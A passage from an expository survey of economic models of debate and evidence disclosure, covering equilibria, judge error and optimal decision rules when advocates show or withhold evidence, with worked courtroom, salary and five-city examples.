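Advocates with opposed interests might still try to coordinate before the debate. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that when sources can discuss their strategies beforehand, no procedure for consulting them privately is both efficient and resistant to collusion. A decision maker can achieve both by consulting sources with conflicting interests publicly and in sequence. Public consultation doesn't prevent collusion when the sources' interests are fairly well aligned, because there are always circumstances in which they can agree in advance on how to persuade her.

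### Evidence without speeches

In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model, advocates can only call witnesses. The model leaves out speeches because, they point out, opening statements in common-law trials must announce the evidence to come, and closing statements remind the jury of it and suggest how to interpret it. They prove that with shared evidence and full reports, whichever side leads, the game always has a separating equilibrium, in which different evidence sets lead to different displays and the judge can tell them all apart.

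They prove this by constructing such an equilibrium. The leader shows everything. If the complete evidence favours the follower, the follower also shows everything, including anything the leader left out. If the complete evidence favours the leader but the leader has left something out, the follower looks for an addition, possibly empty, that makes the total look like the complete evidence in a case the follower ought to win.

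The judge combines the evidence both sides have shown. If it is exactly the complete evidence set for some possible case, she assumes that is the case before her. If it matches no complete set, at least one side has withheld evidence. She then finds for the leader, unless the evidence shown is enough to settle the verdict in the follower's favor.

Suppose the suspect had both a motive and an opportunity. If the defence leads and calls only the motive witness, the prosecution calls the opportunity witness and the judge convicts. If the prosecution leads and calls only the motive witness, the defence calls nobody. The judge then sees the same evidence she would see if the suspect had only a motive, so she acquits. To prevent this, the prosecution calls both witnesses. When the suspect is innocent, only one witness is available, and the judge acquits.

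The construction works because the side that deserves to win on the complete evidence can always win by showing all of it, and the other side cannot take any of it away. The deserving side has all the evidence because evidence is shared, and full reports let it show everything it has. These games may also have worse equilibria, except when no evidence set contains another.

Lipman and Seppi's claims are useful when advocates can show the judge only part of their evidence, because a claim about the rest gives the opponent something to refute. Advocates who can show all their evidence don't need such claims.

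### Learning the state or learning the evidence

D'Agostino and Seidmann's result guarantees that the judge can learn the evidence set, but that set may be less informative than the state. Suppose a guilty suspect frightens away the opportunity witness half the time, so that neither side can call the witness. The prior probabilities are unchanged, but the complete evidence now has three possible forms.

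| Complete evidence | Probability if innocent | Probability if guilty | Probability of guilt given this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive witness | 0.50 | 0.15 | 23 percent |
| Opportunity witness | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both witnesses | 0 | 0.15 | 100 percent |

In the separating equilibrium, the judge always knows which row applies. With a standard of 0.5, she convicts only when both witnesses appear, so she acquits a guilty man in 15 percent of all cases. She would not make fewer mistakes under any other decision rule, because a guilty man whose witness has fled produces the same evidence as an innocent man with only a motive.

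D'Agostino and Seidmann would not count these acquittals as miscarriages of justice. They define a miscarriage by comparing the verdict with the complete evidence, not the facts, which they admit is an abuse of common language. By their standard, the judge does as well as if she could search both lawyers' files. Lipman's simplified model meets the stricter standard of matching the verdict to the facts, because the state alone determines the evidence and refutability ensures that no two states have the same evidence.

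### When the advocates hold different evidence

D'Agostino and Seidmann also describe a version of the suspect's case in which a guilty defendant can call both witnesses but the prosecution can call only one. Suppose the prosecution goes first and is equally likely to have either witness, and the original probabilities still hold. After the motive witness testifies, the probability of guilt is 0.15 / 0.65, or 23 percent. After the opportunity witness testifies, it is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43 percent. The defence will not call the missing witness, so the judge acquits every time. She is wrong in 30 percent of cases, the same as if she had heard no evidence.

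*Direct Implementation with Evidence* uses the term *self-refutable lie* for a lie that only the liar has the evidence to refute. If the prosecution has only the motive witness, the defence's claim that "he had no opportunity" is such a lie, and the defence is unlikely to expose it.

Unequal evidence does not always lead to mistakes. D'Agostino and Seidmann give other examples in which a separating equilibrium survives. In the compensation case, the defendant has all the evidence and the plaintiff has none, yet the judge learns the exact amount. There, the party hurt by a false claim has the document that disproves it. In the suspect's case, a false claim of innocence hurts the prosecution, but only the defence can disprove it.

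### When the advocates cannot show everything

In another version of the game, both sides again have access to every available witness, but each may call only one. If the defence leads and has to call someone, the prosecution can still convict a guilty suspect by calling the other witness, but it can't if it leads. D'Agostino and Seidmann note that the defence would then call nobody, and that the game has no separating equilibrium.

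Letting the advocates make claims would not help. If the prosecution calls the motive witness against a guilty man, the defence can respond exactly as it would if he had only a motive. The same is true of the opportunity witness. Any rule that sometimes convicts the guilty must therefore sometimes convict the innocent. The judge does best by convicting whenever the opportunity witness appears. She then convicts all the guilty, but also everyone who had only an opportunity, so she is wrong in 20 percent of cases.

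Limiting each advocate to one item did no harm in the example with twenty facts, because an advocate could show a "no" as easily as a "yes". In the suspect's case, however, nobody can call a witness to prove that he had no opportunity.

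## When is the judge's decision rule well defined?

With shared evidence and full reports, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge can tell all the evidence sets apart, but she and the advocates may not play it. What the advocates show depends on how the judge will interpret it, and her interpretation depends on what she expects them to show, so there may be several equilibria, each with its own decision rule.

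### Evidence that nobody expected

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the judge should believe after a display of evidence that should never occur. This matters because an advocate considering a departure from his strategy has to predict how she would react, and a strange enough reaction can deter him.

Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of a prosecutor who never presents evidence and a jury that always acquits. The jury presumes innocence and learns nothing, so acquitting is its best choice. The prosecutor expects an acquittal whatever he does, so he has no reason to present evidence. If he did produce a fingerprint, the jury could suppose that he also had an alibi for the defendant, and still acquit. Jiang doesn't think courtrooms work this way, but the equilibrium passes two standard tests, perfection and sequential equilibrium. Both require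 the jury's reaction to make sense if the players occasionally made mistakes, but they allow almost any pattern of mistakes, including one in which prosecutors accidentally reveal exonerating evidence more often than damaging evidence.

D'Agostino and Seidmann limit such reactions by requiring the judge to accept whatever the evidence directly proves, a condition Lipman and Seppi call *feasibility*.

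Without this condition, the suspect's case would have an equilibrium in which every guilty man goes free. The defence goes first and calls the motive witness whenever she is available, and the prosecution adds nothing. The judge always acquits, even if both witnesses testify. When she sees the motive witness alone, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.375, so acquitting is reasonable. Acquitting after seeing both witnesses would be absurd, but in this equilibrium they never both testify. The judge is wrong in 30 percent of cases. Feasibility would require her to convict on seeing both witnesses, so the prosecution would call both and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

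D'Agostino and Seidmann also don't let the judge infer anything from an unexpected move that the advocates don't know. The advocates know which witnesses exist but not always whether the suspect is guilty. In the example of the frightened witness, an unexpected move could convince the judge that only the motive witness was available, but she would then have to put the probability of guilt at 23 percent.

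Neither restriction helps when the evidence is consistent with both verdicts. If the defence unexpectedly recalls the opportunity witness, feasibility lets the judge believe either that the suspect had only an opportunity or that he had both.

### Two solutions to the suspect's case

The probabilities are 0.5 for motive only, 0.2 for opportunity only and 0.3 for both. The judge convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence. Each of the two decision rules below is part of an equilibrium, whichever side leads.

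| Witnesses the judge has seen | Verdict in the accurate equilibrium | Verdict in the inaccurate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Motive witness only | Acquit | Acquit |
| Opportunity witness only | Acquit | Convict |
| Both | Convict | Convict |

In the accurate equilibrium, both witnesses testify whenever the suspect is guilty. The judge therefore knows that the suspect is innocent if she sees only one witness testify, and every verdict is right.

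In the inaccurate equilibrium, the leader calls the motive witness if she is the only one available and the opportunity witness in every other case. The follower calls nobody. The judge now sees the opportunity witness alone both when the suspect had only an opportunity and when he had both. The probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6,

so she convicts. If she sees the motive witness alone, she knows that he had only a motive, and she acquits. Both verdicts are her best response to what the advocates do.

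The advocates can't gain by changing their behaviour either. Suppose the prosecution leads. Against a guilty suspect, it already wins by calling the opportunity witness. Calling both witnesses would also win, and calling only the motive witness would lead to an acquittal, because the defence would stay silent. Once the opportunity witness has testified, the defence can't change the outcome, because calling the motive witness would prove its client's guilt, and recalling the opportunity witness would leave the judge thinking he is probably guilty.

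If the defence leads, a guilty suspect loses whatever his lawyer does. If the lawyer calls only the motive witness, the prosecution responds with both witnesses and wins, so the lawyer loses nothing by calling the opportunity witness. When the suspect is innocent, whichever side leads has only one witness to call, and the other side can only recall that witness or stay silent. Neither choice affects the verdict.

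The judge now convicts an innocent man in 20 percent of all cases, and the prosecution wins 50 percent of its cases instead of 30 percent. The innocent man has no way to distinguish himself from a guilty one. Economists often discard equilibria by asking who would gain from an unexpected move. D'Agostino and Seidmann explain that this doesn't work here, because a litigant wants the same verdict in every state. Any move that would help an innocent defendant would be equally attractive to a guilty one who could make it.

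The opposite mistake can't persist. If the leader called only the motive witness against guilty suspects, the judge would put the probability of guilt at 0.375 and acquit, so the prosecution would then call both witnesses and win.

In the suspect's case, the judge is either never wrong or wrong one time in five, depending on which equilibrium people play. D'Agostino and Seidmann do not choose between these equilibria. When they ask which speaking order a litigant prefers, they compare all the equilibrium outcomes under one order with all those under the other.

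### Announcing the rule in advance

A judge who can commit to a decision rule can avoid this problem by announcing the accurate rule before the debate. Nobody then has to guess how she will interpret the evidence, because the rule specifies her decision for every possible display.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, define judge error for this case. Their advocates know each other's options, so once the judge has announced a rule, each state is a separate zero-sum game. Each side's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. Suppose the prosecution won 70 percent of the time in one equilibrium and 50 percent in another. The defence's strategy in the second equilibrium holds the prosecution to at most 50 percent. The defence could gain by switching to that strategy in the first, so the first is not an equilibrium.

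The chance of a wrong verdict in each state therefore has a single value, and the judge can average over states:

judge error = sum over states of (probability of the state) × (cost of a mistake in that state) × (chance that the wrong advocate wins).

If every mistake counts as 1, the accurate rule for the suspect's case has an error of 0 and the inaccurate rule has an error of 0.2. The advocates may still have several equally good ways to play. Under the accurate rule, for instance, a guilty suspect's lawyer loses whether he calls the motive witness, the opportunity witness or both, so his choice makes no difference to the judge.

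Commitment lets the judge choose which equilibrium people play. It gives her no new information here, since she already learns the complete evidence in the accurate equilibrium. In other debate games the best rule may be harder to find, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that checking whether a perfect one exists is computationally hard.

Heckett and Conitzer's model also gives the judge more power than she would have in some real debates. The advocates move simultaneously, and the model represents a debate with several turns by treating each advocate's whole plan of replies as one move. The judge could then reward a follower for a plan such as "whatever the leader shows, I will show a document". In a real debate she sees only the follower's reply to what the leader showed, and she can't know how he would have replied to something else. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their results on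 accuracy hold when the judge can't enforce every rule.

### When the advocates don't know each other's evidence

Even with commitment, the judge's error may not have a single value if the advocates have private information. Heckett and Conitzer point out that different equilibria can then lead to different losses for the judge.

Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The defence has a parking ticket if he is guilty and a train ticket if he is innocent. The prosecution doesn't know which ticket the defence has, and in either case it can call one of two witnesses, Ann or Bob. The judge announces that she will convict if Ann testifies and the defence shows the parking ticket, or if Bob testifies and the defence shows the train ticket. She will acquit for the other two combinations. A side that presents no evidence loses.

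If the prosecutor always calls Ann, he wins against every guilty suspect and loses against every innocent one. If he always calls Bob, the outcomes are reversed. He wins half the time either way, so he has no reason to prefer one witness. But the judge is always right if the prosecutor calls Ann and always wrong if he calls Bob, so her accuracy depends on a choice that makes no difference to him. The rule is foolish, since she could decide on the ticket alone, but it isolates this problem.

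The game as a whole is still zero-sum, and the prosecution wins half of all cases in every equilibrium. The advocates care only about that overall rate, but the judge also cares which cases the prosecution wins. If the prosecutor could see the tickets, each state would be a separate game with its own fixed chance of conviction. Because this information is private, the states form a single game in which only the average chance of conviction is fixed.

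Heckett and Conitzer's solution is a symmetric version, which they call a distinguishing debate game. Both advocates draw on the same list of possible arguments, and each is equally likely to be the one who should win. In their example, two economists argue about the minimum wage, and the politician judging them wants to find out which one has more historical cases to cite. Both economists know who has more, even if they don't know exactly which cases the other can cite.

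There are then two games to consider, one in which the first advocate ought to win and one in which the second ought to. Each is zero-sum, and in each the judge makes a mistake exactly when the undeserving side wins. Every mistake costs her the same amount. The figure the advocates are fighting over is therefore the same one that she cares about, and it has a single value:

judge error = ½ × (first advocate's chance of winning when the second ought to win + second advocate's chance of winning when the first ought to win).

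The judge's decision rule is well defined only if the advocates know who ought to win. If the prosecutor in the ticket example knew whether the suspect was guilty, he would call Ann against the guilty and Bob against the innocent, and he would win every time. The judge would then be wrong in exactly half of all cases, which is a high error rate but a definite one. The assumption that advocates know who ought to win fits an expert who knows the facts are against him better than a lawyer who doesn't know whether his client is guilty.

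### A slight preference for the whole truth

A judge who can't commit needs some other reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, propose one for games with a single advocate. An equilibrium is *truth-leaning* if it meets two conditions. First, an advocate who would do just as well by showing all his evidence as by withholding some shows it all. Second, if the advocate shows a set of evidence the judge didn't expect, the judge assumes it is all the advocate has.

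Hart and colleagues derive these conditions by changing the game slightly. They give the advocate a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth and make him tell it with at least a tiny probability, as he might if he attached a document by mistake. They then let the bonus and the probability shrink to zero.

In their example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean who wants to pay him what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have only bad news, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Another 20 percent have only good news and are worth 102. The last 5 percent have one piece of each and are worth 42.

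In one equilibrium, everyone with good news shows it and nothing else. The dean pays them 90, the average of 102 and 42 weighted by how common each value is among them. He pays silent professors 50, the average for those with no evidence and those hiding bad news. In another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60. If a professor showed good news, the dean would suspect him of hiding bad news too, value him at 42 and pay him less than if he had kept quiet. The average squared difference between salary and value is 294 in the first equilibrium and 594 in the second.

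Truth-leaning rules out the silent equilibrium. No professor is expected to show good news in that equilibrium, so a dean who sees some must take it at face value and pay 102. Every professor with good news would then show it.

The dean could not do better by announcing a salary schedule in advance. To stop professors from hiding bad news, he would have to pay more for it than for silence. He would then pay a professor worth 30 more than one worth 60, which is worse than paying them both 50. Hart and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, an advocate only imitates someone of higher value, so to separate the two, the judge would have to give the larger reward to the one who deserves less. Commitment therefore gains her nothing, and all truth-leaning equilibria have the same outcome as her best announced rule. In Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier work on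 a listener who either accepts or rejects a speaker's request, some equilibrium matches the best announced rule, but others may not.

The theorem requires a single advocate who wants the largest possible reward whatever his evidence, and who can always show all of that evidence. If he can imitate a second person who can imitate a third, he must also be able to imitate the third. The reward can be any number, and for any belief the judge holds there must be one best reward, with her expected payoff falling steadily on either side of it. Hart and colleagues give counterexamples for each condition except a technical one about smoothness.

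Experimental subjects did not behave as the theorem predicts. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in a later article also called *Evidence Games*, found that commitment raised the reward of the person with the evidence and made the other person's evaluation more accurate. They attribute this to an aversion to lying much stronger than a tiny bonus. Some people reveal bad news even though it costs them money, and someone who can commit can take advantage of this.

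In the dean's example, suppose hiding bad news troubles a professor as much as losing 15 in salary. Without commitment, the dean pays 30 for bad news and 50 for silence. Hiding bad news is then worth 35 to the professor, so he hides it. If the dean promises 41 for bad news and 55 for silence, hiding it is worth only 40, so the professor reveals it. Both salaries are also closer to the truth than 50 was. But the dean has to keep his promise after seeing the bad news, when he would rather pay 30.

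### When there are only two verdicts

A judge who must convict or acquit can't adjust a reward by small amounts, so Hart and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover her. Jiang shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist in such cases.

An aircraft maker wants the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the maker has evidence of this with probability 2/3. It never has evidence that a design is good. The FAA considers approving a bad design twice as harmful as approving a good one is beneficial, so it approves only if the probability that the design is good is at least 2/3. If the maker hides evidence of a bad design with probability *p*, then when it presents no evidence, the probability that the design is good is 3 / (4 + 2*p*).

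Suppose the maker always discloses bad evidence. Silence then implies a 75 percent chance that the design is good, so the regulator approves, and the maker would do better to hide the evidence. If the maker always hides the evidence, the chance falls to 50 percent and the regulator rejects every design. Hiding the evidence then gains the maker nothing, so truth-leaning requires it to disclose. Nor can the maker settle on disclosing only some of the time, because it would always hide the evidence if silence ever led to approval, and truth-leaning would make it always disclose if silence never did.

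The game does have ordinary equilibria, and in all of them the maker hides bad evidence at least a quarter of the time and the regulator rejects every design. The verdict is therefore well defined, although the maker's behaviour is not.

Jiang considers two ways to choose among these equilibria. The first is to give the maker a tiny reward for disclosure, as Hart and colleagues do, but without requiring it to disclose whenever it is otherwise indifferent. As the reward shrinks, the maker ends up hiding bad evidence exactly a quarter of the time. The second is to make the maker slightly unsure of the regulator's standard. Silence then has a small chance of success and disclosure has none, so the maker always hides the evidence. Jiang calls the limit of such equilibria as the uncertainty vanishes *purifiable*, and shows that a purifiable equilibrium always exists.

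### Several advocates and the courtroom

Commitment can also be unnecessary when there are several advocates. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, describe a dean who has one post to give and several departments that want it. Each department can prove some things about the person it would hire. A department can only try to make the dean's estimate of its own candidate as high as possible, so it behaves as if it were alone with the dean. If the dean values the physics candidate at 50 and the chemistry candidate at 55 when their departments prove nothing, chemistry gets the post unless physics proves a value above 55. In that case the post goes to whichever department proves the higher value. The dean would make these choices after seeing the evidence even if he hadn't committed to them beforehand.

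Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even if the judge can't commit to a decision rule, some equilibrium gives the same outcome as the best rule the judge could have announced, though other equilibria may be worse. Each advocate must be able to show all its evidence, and what one advocate knows must be statistically independent of what the others know. An advocate's evidence may change its preferences over outcomes only by reversing their order, a condition that always holds when there are two verdicts. The judge's payoff must also be a sum of separate parts, one for each advocate's information.

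Trials break at least two of these conditions. The two sides' evidence is rarely independent because it comes from the same events, and when they share evidence it is identical. The suspect's case also fails the condition on the judge's payoff, because a motive counts towards guilt only if the suspect also had an opportunity. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain that when evidence is correlated, the best announced rule uses one advocate's report to keep another honest. Judges in debate games rely on the same check between advocates.

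Hart and colleagues apply their result to courts. They argue that if laws and precedents can achieve no more than a truth-leaning equilibrium would, a court gains nothing by promising not to hold a defendant's silence against him, as American courts do. They prefer the English approach, in which the police warn suspects that leaving out something they later rely on in court may harm their defence. This rewards telling the whole truth early. But their model has one advocate and a punishment that can take any value, while a criminal jury hears two advocates and chooses between two verdicts.

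D'Agostino and Seidmann reject truth-leaning, the idea that litigants are inclined to tell the whole truth, as "surely inappropriate" for trials, and they would say the same of presidential debates. The rest of their model treats winning as the lawyer's job.

The inaccurate equilibrium in the suspect's case is still fragile, because it requires a prosecutor with two witnesses to let the judge hear only one. Jiang suggests that he wouldn't do this if he didn't know how lenient the judge was. Suppose one judge in ten convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.7. The opportunity witness alone raises it to 0.6, which wouldn't persuade that judge, but both witnesses together would persuade any judge. A prosecutor who cares only about winning therefore makes sure that both testify, whether he leads or follows. The opportunity witness then appears alone only when the suspect is innocent,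 so every judge who hears only that witness acquits the suspect.

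## What is the best rule when each side may make only one argument?

Even if a judge announces her decision rule in advance, there may be no perfect rule if she lacks the time to hear all the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) find the best rule for a judge who can hear only two arguments, using an example small enough to solve completely.

Suppose two advocates disagree about whether education has improved in most cities among Brussels, Cairo, Mexico City, Bangkok and Manila. What happened in each city supports one side or the other. Glazer and Rubinstein call such facts *aspects* and number them 1 to 5. Each aspect is equally likely to support either side, independently of the others, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. The side supported by three or more aspects should win. Both advocates know which side each aspect supports, but the judge doesn't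 know this for any of them.

To make an argument, an advocate shows that one aspect supports his side. He can't lie, concede an aspect to his opponent or make claims he doesn't prove, and he loses if he has nothing to show. The judge has time for only two arguments. With time for three, she would never be wrong, because she could ask one advocate to show that three aspects support his side and rule against him if he failed.

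A mistake is a state in which the wrong side wins even though both advocates play as well as they can. A state in which the wrong side wins half the time counts as half a mistake. A judge who heard nothing would be wrong in 16 of the 32 states. Glazer and Rubinstein compare three ways for the judge to use the two arguments she can hear.

| Format | Fewest possible mistakes | Chance of a wrong verdict |
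|---|---|---|
| One advocate shows two aspects | 4 | 12.5 percent |
| Each advocate shows one aspect, at the same time | 5 | 15.6 percent |
| One advocate shows an aspect and the other replies with one | 3 | 9.4 percent |

### One speaker with two arguments

The judge makes fewer mistakes if she requires two aspects with consecutive numbers than if she accepts any two. If she accepts any two, the speaker wins wrongly in the ten states where he has exactly two aspects. Under the consecutive rule, which Rubinstein works through in *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, there are only five mistakes. The speaker wins wrongly in the four states where he has only two aspects and they are consecutive, and he loses wrongly in the state where he has 1, 3 and 5.

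The best rule divides the aspects into a group of three and a group of two, and requires the speaker to show two aspects from the same group. In the example, he could show two Far Eastern cities or two of the others. Anyone who has three aspects must have two in the same group, so a speaker who deserves to win can always do so. The judge is wrong only in the four states where the speaker has exactly two aspects, both in the same group.

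The judge can't do better with one speaker. Every pair she accepts leads to one mistake, in the state where the speaker has only that pair. She also makes a mistake whenever the speaker has three aspects and she accepts no pair among them. To avoid every mistake of this second kind, she must accept at least four pairs, which means at least four mistakes. If she accepted only three, she would wrongly reject the speaker in at least two states and make at least five mistakes in total.

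### Two arguments at once

When both advocates speak at the same time, one of the best rules places the aspects on a circle, so that 5 is next to 1. The second advocate wins if the aspect he shows is next to the one the first advocate shows. If the first advocate has three aspects in a row, he shows the middle one and wins.

Suppose instead that the first advocate has only aspects 1 and 2, so he ought to lose. His opponent could beat 1 by showing 5, or beat 2 by showing 3, but has to choose without knowing which one he will face. Both sides can only guess, so the wrong side wins half the time. The same happens whenever the first advocate has exactly two aspects and they are neighbours, or exactly three that are not all in a row. There are five states of each kind, so the judge makes 10 × ½ = 5 mistakes.

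### An argument and a reply

If one advocate leads and the other follows, the follower no longer has to guess. Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, says this makes it easier for the side that is right to "corner" its opponent. But taking turns isn't enough on its own. If the judge kept the circle rule, the follower would always find the right neighbour when he had it. The leader would then lose all five states in which he has three aspects that are not in a row, so the judge would still make five mistakes.

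Glazer and Rubinstein get the number down to three with the following rule.

| Aspect the leader shows | Replies that win for the follower | Replies that lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 and 5 |
| 4 | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

Suppose the leader has 1, 4 and 5, so he ought to win. If he shows 1 or 4, the follower can reply with 2 and win. If he shows 5, the follower needs 1 or 4 to win and has neither. The leader therefore shows 5, and the verdict is right.

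Now suppose the leader has 1, 3 and 5. He should win again, but he loses, because the follower has 2 and 4 and can use one of them to defeat whichever aspect the leader shows. The other two mistakes favour the leader. If he has only 1 and 2, he wins by showing 1, because the follower needs 2 to defeat it and doesn't have it. If he has only 3 and 4, he wins in the same way by showing 3.

Lipman explains the table by treating the leader's argument as a claim to three aspects, which the follower has to refute. Showing aspect 2, for example, amounts to claiming 2, 3 and 5, so the follower wins by proving that 3 or 5 is his. If every aspect stood for one such claim, the leader could make only five claims. But there are ten ways to have exactly three aspects out of five, so he could not claim the other five combinations, and the judge would make five mistakes.

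She can reduce this number by letting some aspects stand for a looser claim. Showing 1 means "I have 1, 2 and at least one more." This covers three of the ten possible majorities, but the follower can refute only the part about 2, so the judge wrongly believes a leader who has only 1 and 2. Showing 3 likewise means "I have 3, 4 and at least one more." These two loose claims cover six majorities and the three exact claims cover three more, which leaves only the majority of 1, 3 and 5 uncovered. The judge makes three mistakes, one for the missing majority and one for each loose claim.

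Mistakes arise because the leader has too few possible moves. Glazer and Rubinstein show that all the mistakes disappear if he can also concede an aspect, even though each side still makes only one move. He then has ten possible moves, five arguments and five concessions, which is enough for each majority of three to have its own. For instance, a leader who has aspects 1, 2 and 4 concedes aspect 5. Under the rule, this counts as a claim to have 1, 2 and 4, and the follower can't refute it.

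### Why the best rule looks inconsistent

For some pairs of arguments in the table, which argument wins depends on the order in which they are shown. For example, the leader wins by showing 1 if the follower replies with 3, but also by showing 3 if the follower replies with 1. This is strange because it seems natural to expect one of the two arguments to be stronger.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this intuition the *debate consistency principle*. In its original form, if *x* wins when *y* is the reply, *y* must not win when *x* is the reply. Their later paper on the pragmatics of debate uses a stricter version, which requires that exactly one argument in every pair defeat the other when used as a reply. The table breaks the stricter version in another way because, as Blanchenay points out, 4 and 5 each defeat the other. The arguments also can't be ranked by strength, since 2 defeats 1, 1 defeats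 5 and 5 defeats 2, but none of these works in reverse.

Every rule that makes only three mistakes breaks the principle. Five aspects form ten pairs, so a consistent rule needs at least ten winning replies, one for each pair. But under a rule with only three mistakes, at least two aspects have only one winning reply each, and no aspect has more than two, so there are at most 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 winning replies. A judge who insisted on consistency would make at least five mistakes, and she could keep the number to five by letting each aspect lose to the next two around the circle.

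### What a reply reveals

The aspects are independent, so the judge can't infer anything about one from another. If she learned from a neutral source that aspect 1 supported the leader and aspect 3 the follower, each side would be equally likely to be right. But she can infer much more from the same two facts when the advocates choose to show them.

Suppose the leader shows his lowest-numbered winning argument if he has one, and the follower does the same with his replies. An advocate who can't win shows his lowest-numbered aspect. If the leader shows 1 and the follower replies with 3, the judge can infer that the follower doesn't have 2, because he would have won by showing it. The leader therefore has 1 and 2, and he has a majority if he also has at least one of the two remaining aspects, which happens with probability ¾.

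Suppose the leader shows 2 and the follower replies with 3. The leader can't have 1, because he would have shown it and won. He also can't have both 4 and 5, because he would have won by showing 4. He therefore has at most two aspects, so the follower is certainly right. Aspect 3 loses as a reply in one case and wins in the other because the judge draws different conclusions about what the advocates didn't show.

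Glazer and Rubinstein connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's work on how remarks in conversation convey more than their literal meaning. Grice's explanation assumes that speakers cooperate, but advocates don't. In a debate, the extra meaning comes from the decision rule, under which replying to 1 with 3 amounts to an admission about 2, whether or not the follower wants to make it.

### What students in Tel Aviv thought

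Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge replies this way, and surveyed students at Tel Aviv University. In one question, the student is arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and an opponent has just proved that it got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to mention only one. Of 38 students, 50 percent chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok for another 62 students, 78 percent chose Brussels.

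Because students might have believed that education in neighbouring countries rises and falls together, Glazer and Rubinstein also asked about two television channels. An expert has written a report for each weekday saying which channel is better that day. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with either Wednesday's or Thursday's. Of 58 students, 69 percent chose Wednesday's.

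For samples of this size, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points for Manila, 10 for Brussels and 12 for Wednesday. Chance is unlikely to explain preferences this strong, so they are good evidence that these students thought a reply's strength depended on what it answered. Rubinstein later got similar results from about 600 students, 51 percent of whom chose Manila.

But the surveys don't show why. Students may have inferred, as in the model, that anyone who skips Manila must have bad news about it, or they may have felt that a reply should stay close to the subject. They were also choosing what to say, so their answers don't show what would have persuaded a judge. Glazer and Rubinstein say that their intuition needs more experimental research.

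Rubinstein describes a survey that comes closer to testing whether people make inferences from what someone chooses to show. Another player draws one card from each of two packs of cards numbered 1 to 100, and wants you to believe that the two cards add up to more than 100. He may show you only one, and he shows a 59. He presumably showed his higher card, so the other is probably below the 42 needed for a total above 100. If he had picked the card at random, the total would probably be above 100. Of more than 1,500 people, 57 percent guessed that the total was not above 100.

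Support for the best one-speaker rule is much weaker. Rubinstein described an exam with three questions on one page and two on another. A student answers two questions of his choice to show that he could answer at least three of the five. Under the grouping rule, two correct answers from the same page should be more convincing. Of 1,300 respondents, 28 percent agreed, 19 percent preferred answers from different pages, and the rest saw no difference. Rubinstein also warned that he has an interest in reporting surveys that support his theory.

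### How much depends on the example?

Five is the smallest odd number of aspects that makes the problem interesting, because with three the judge could ask one speaker to show two and would never be wrong. *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, examines larger numbers, but only with a single speaker. If there are 21 aspects and the judge accepts any three, she is wrong almost half the time, because nearly every speaker has three to show. The best grouping rule in their experiments divided the aspects into seven groups of three and required the speaker to show a complete group. Counting the states directly gives an error rate of 27 percent for this rule, though Chevaleyre and Maudet report 21 percent. They leave debates with replies to future work, so it is unclear how much a reply helps when there are many aspects.

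The result also depends on the aspects having equal weight. If one aspect counted for more than the other four together, the judge could ask the leader to show it and would need no reply from the other debater. The result depends less on treating all mistakes as equally serious. Glazer and Rubinstein note in a later paper that a verdict against all five aspects seems worse than a verdict against three. But all three mistakes under the best rule occur when the aspects are split three to two, so the rule would still be best for a judge who minded mistakes in more lopsided cases more.

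The judge would follow the rule even if she hadn't committed to it before the debate. For example, if the leader argues 1 and the follower replies with 3, the leader still has a 75 percent chance of being right, so she wants to find for him. If the follower replies with 2 instead, that chance is only 20 percent, so she wants to find for the follower. The rule requires the same decision in both cases.

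Without an announcement, however, the players might settle on a different equilibrium. In a particularly natural one, the leader shows the lowest-numbered aspect that supports him, and the follower replies with the next one that supports the follower. The judge counts the aspects she can infer from these two arguments and rules for the leader if he has at least as many as the follower. She makes seven mistakes in this equilibrium instead of three.

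Even a judge who can announce a rule must be able to explain it, and the three-mistake table would be hard to put into ordinary words. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this is why such rules don't appear in real debates. In the five-city example, suppose a rule can refer only to whether a city is in the Far East. The best rule with a reply then requires the follower to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. The judge makes seven mistakes under this rule but would make only four if she asked a single advocate for two cities from the same group, so with this vocabulary she does better without an opponent.

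## How accurate can a judge be when the right side has more evidence?

Under the best rule for the five cities, the judge makes mistakes only when the facts are split three to two. Heckett and Conitzer ask how accurate a judge can be when the right side has many more arguments than the wrong side but she can check only a few. She announces in advance each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments they might present.

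### Measuring how much choice each side had

In the minimum-wage example, the politician wants to know whether past increases went with higher or lower productivity. She knows of 200 historical periods, such as Japan from 1960 to 1980, and believes that 40 of them contain an increase. She believes that 32 of these cases support one answer and 8 support the other, but she doesn't know which answer the 32 support. She has time to check eight cases, so she asks each of the two economists for four. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support his side loses.

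Each economist can easily find four cases, so the judge learns nothing when both do. Nine cases from one economist would settle the question, but the judge can check only eight.

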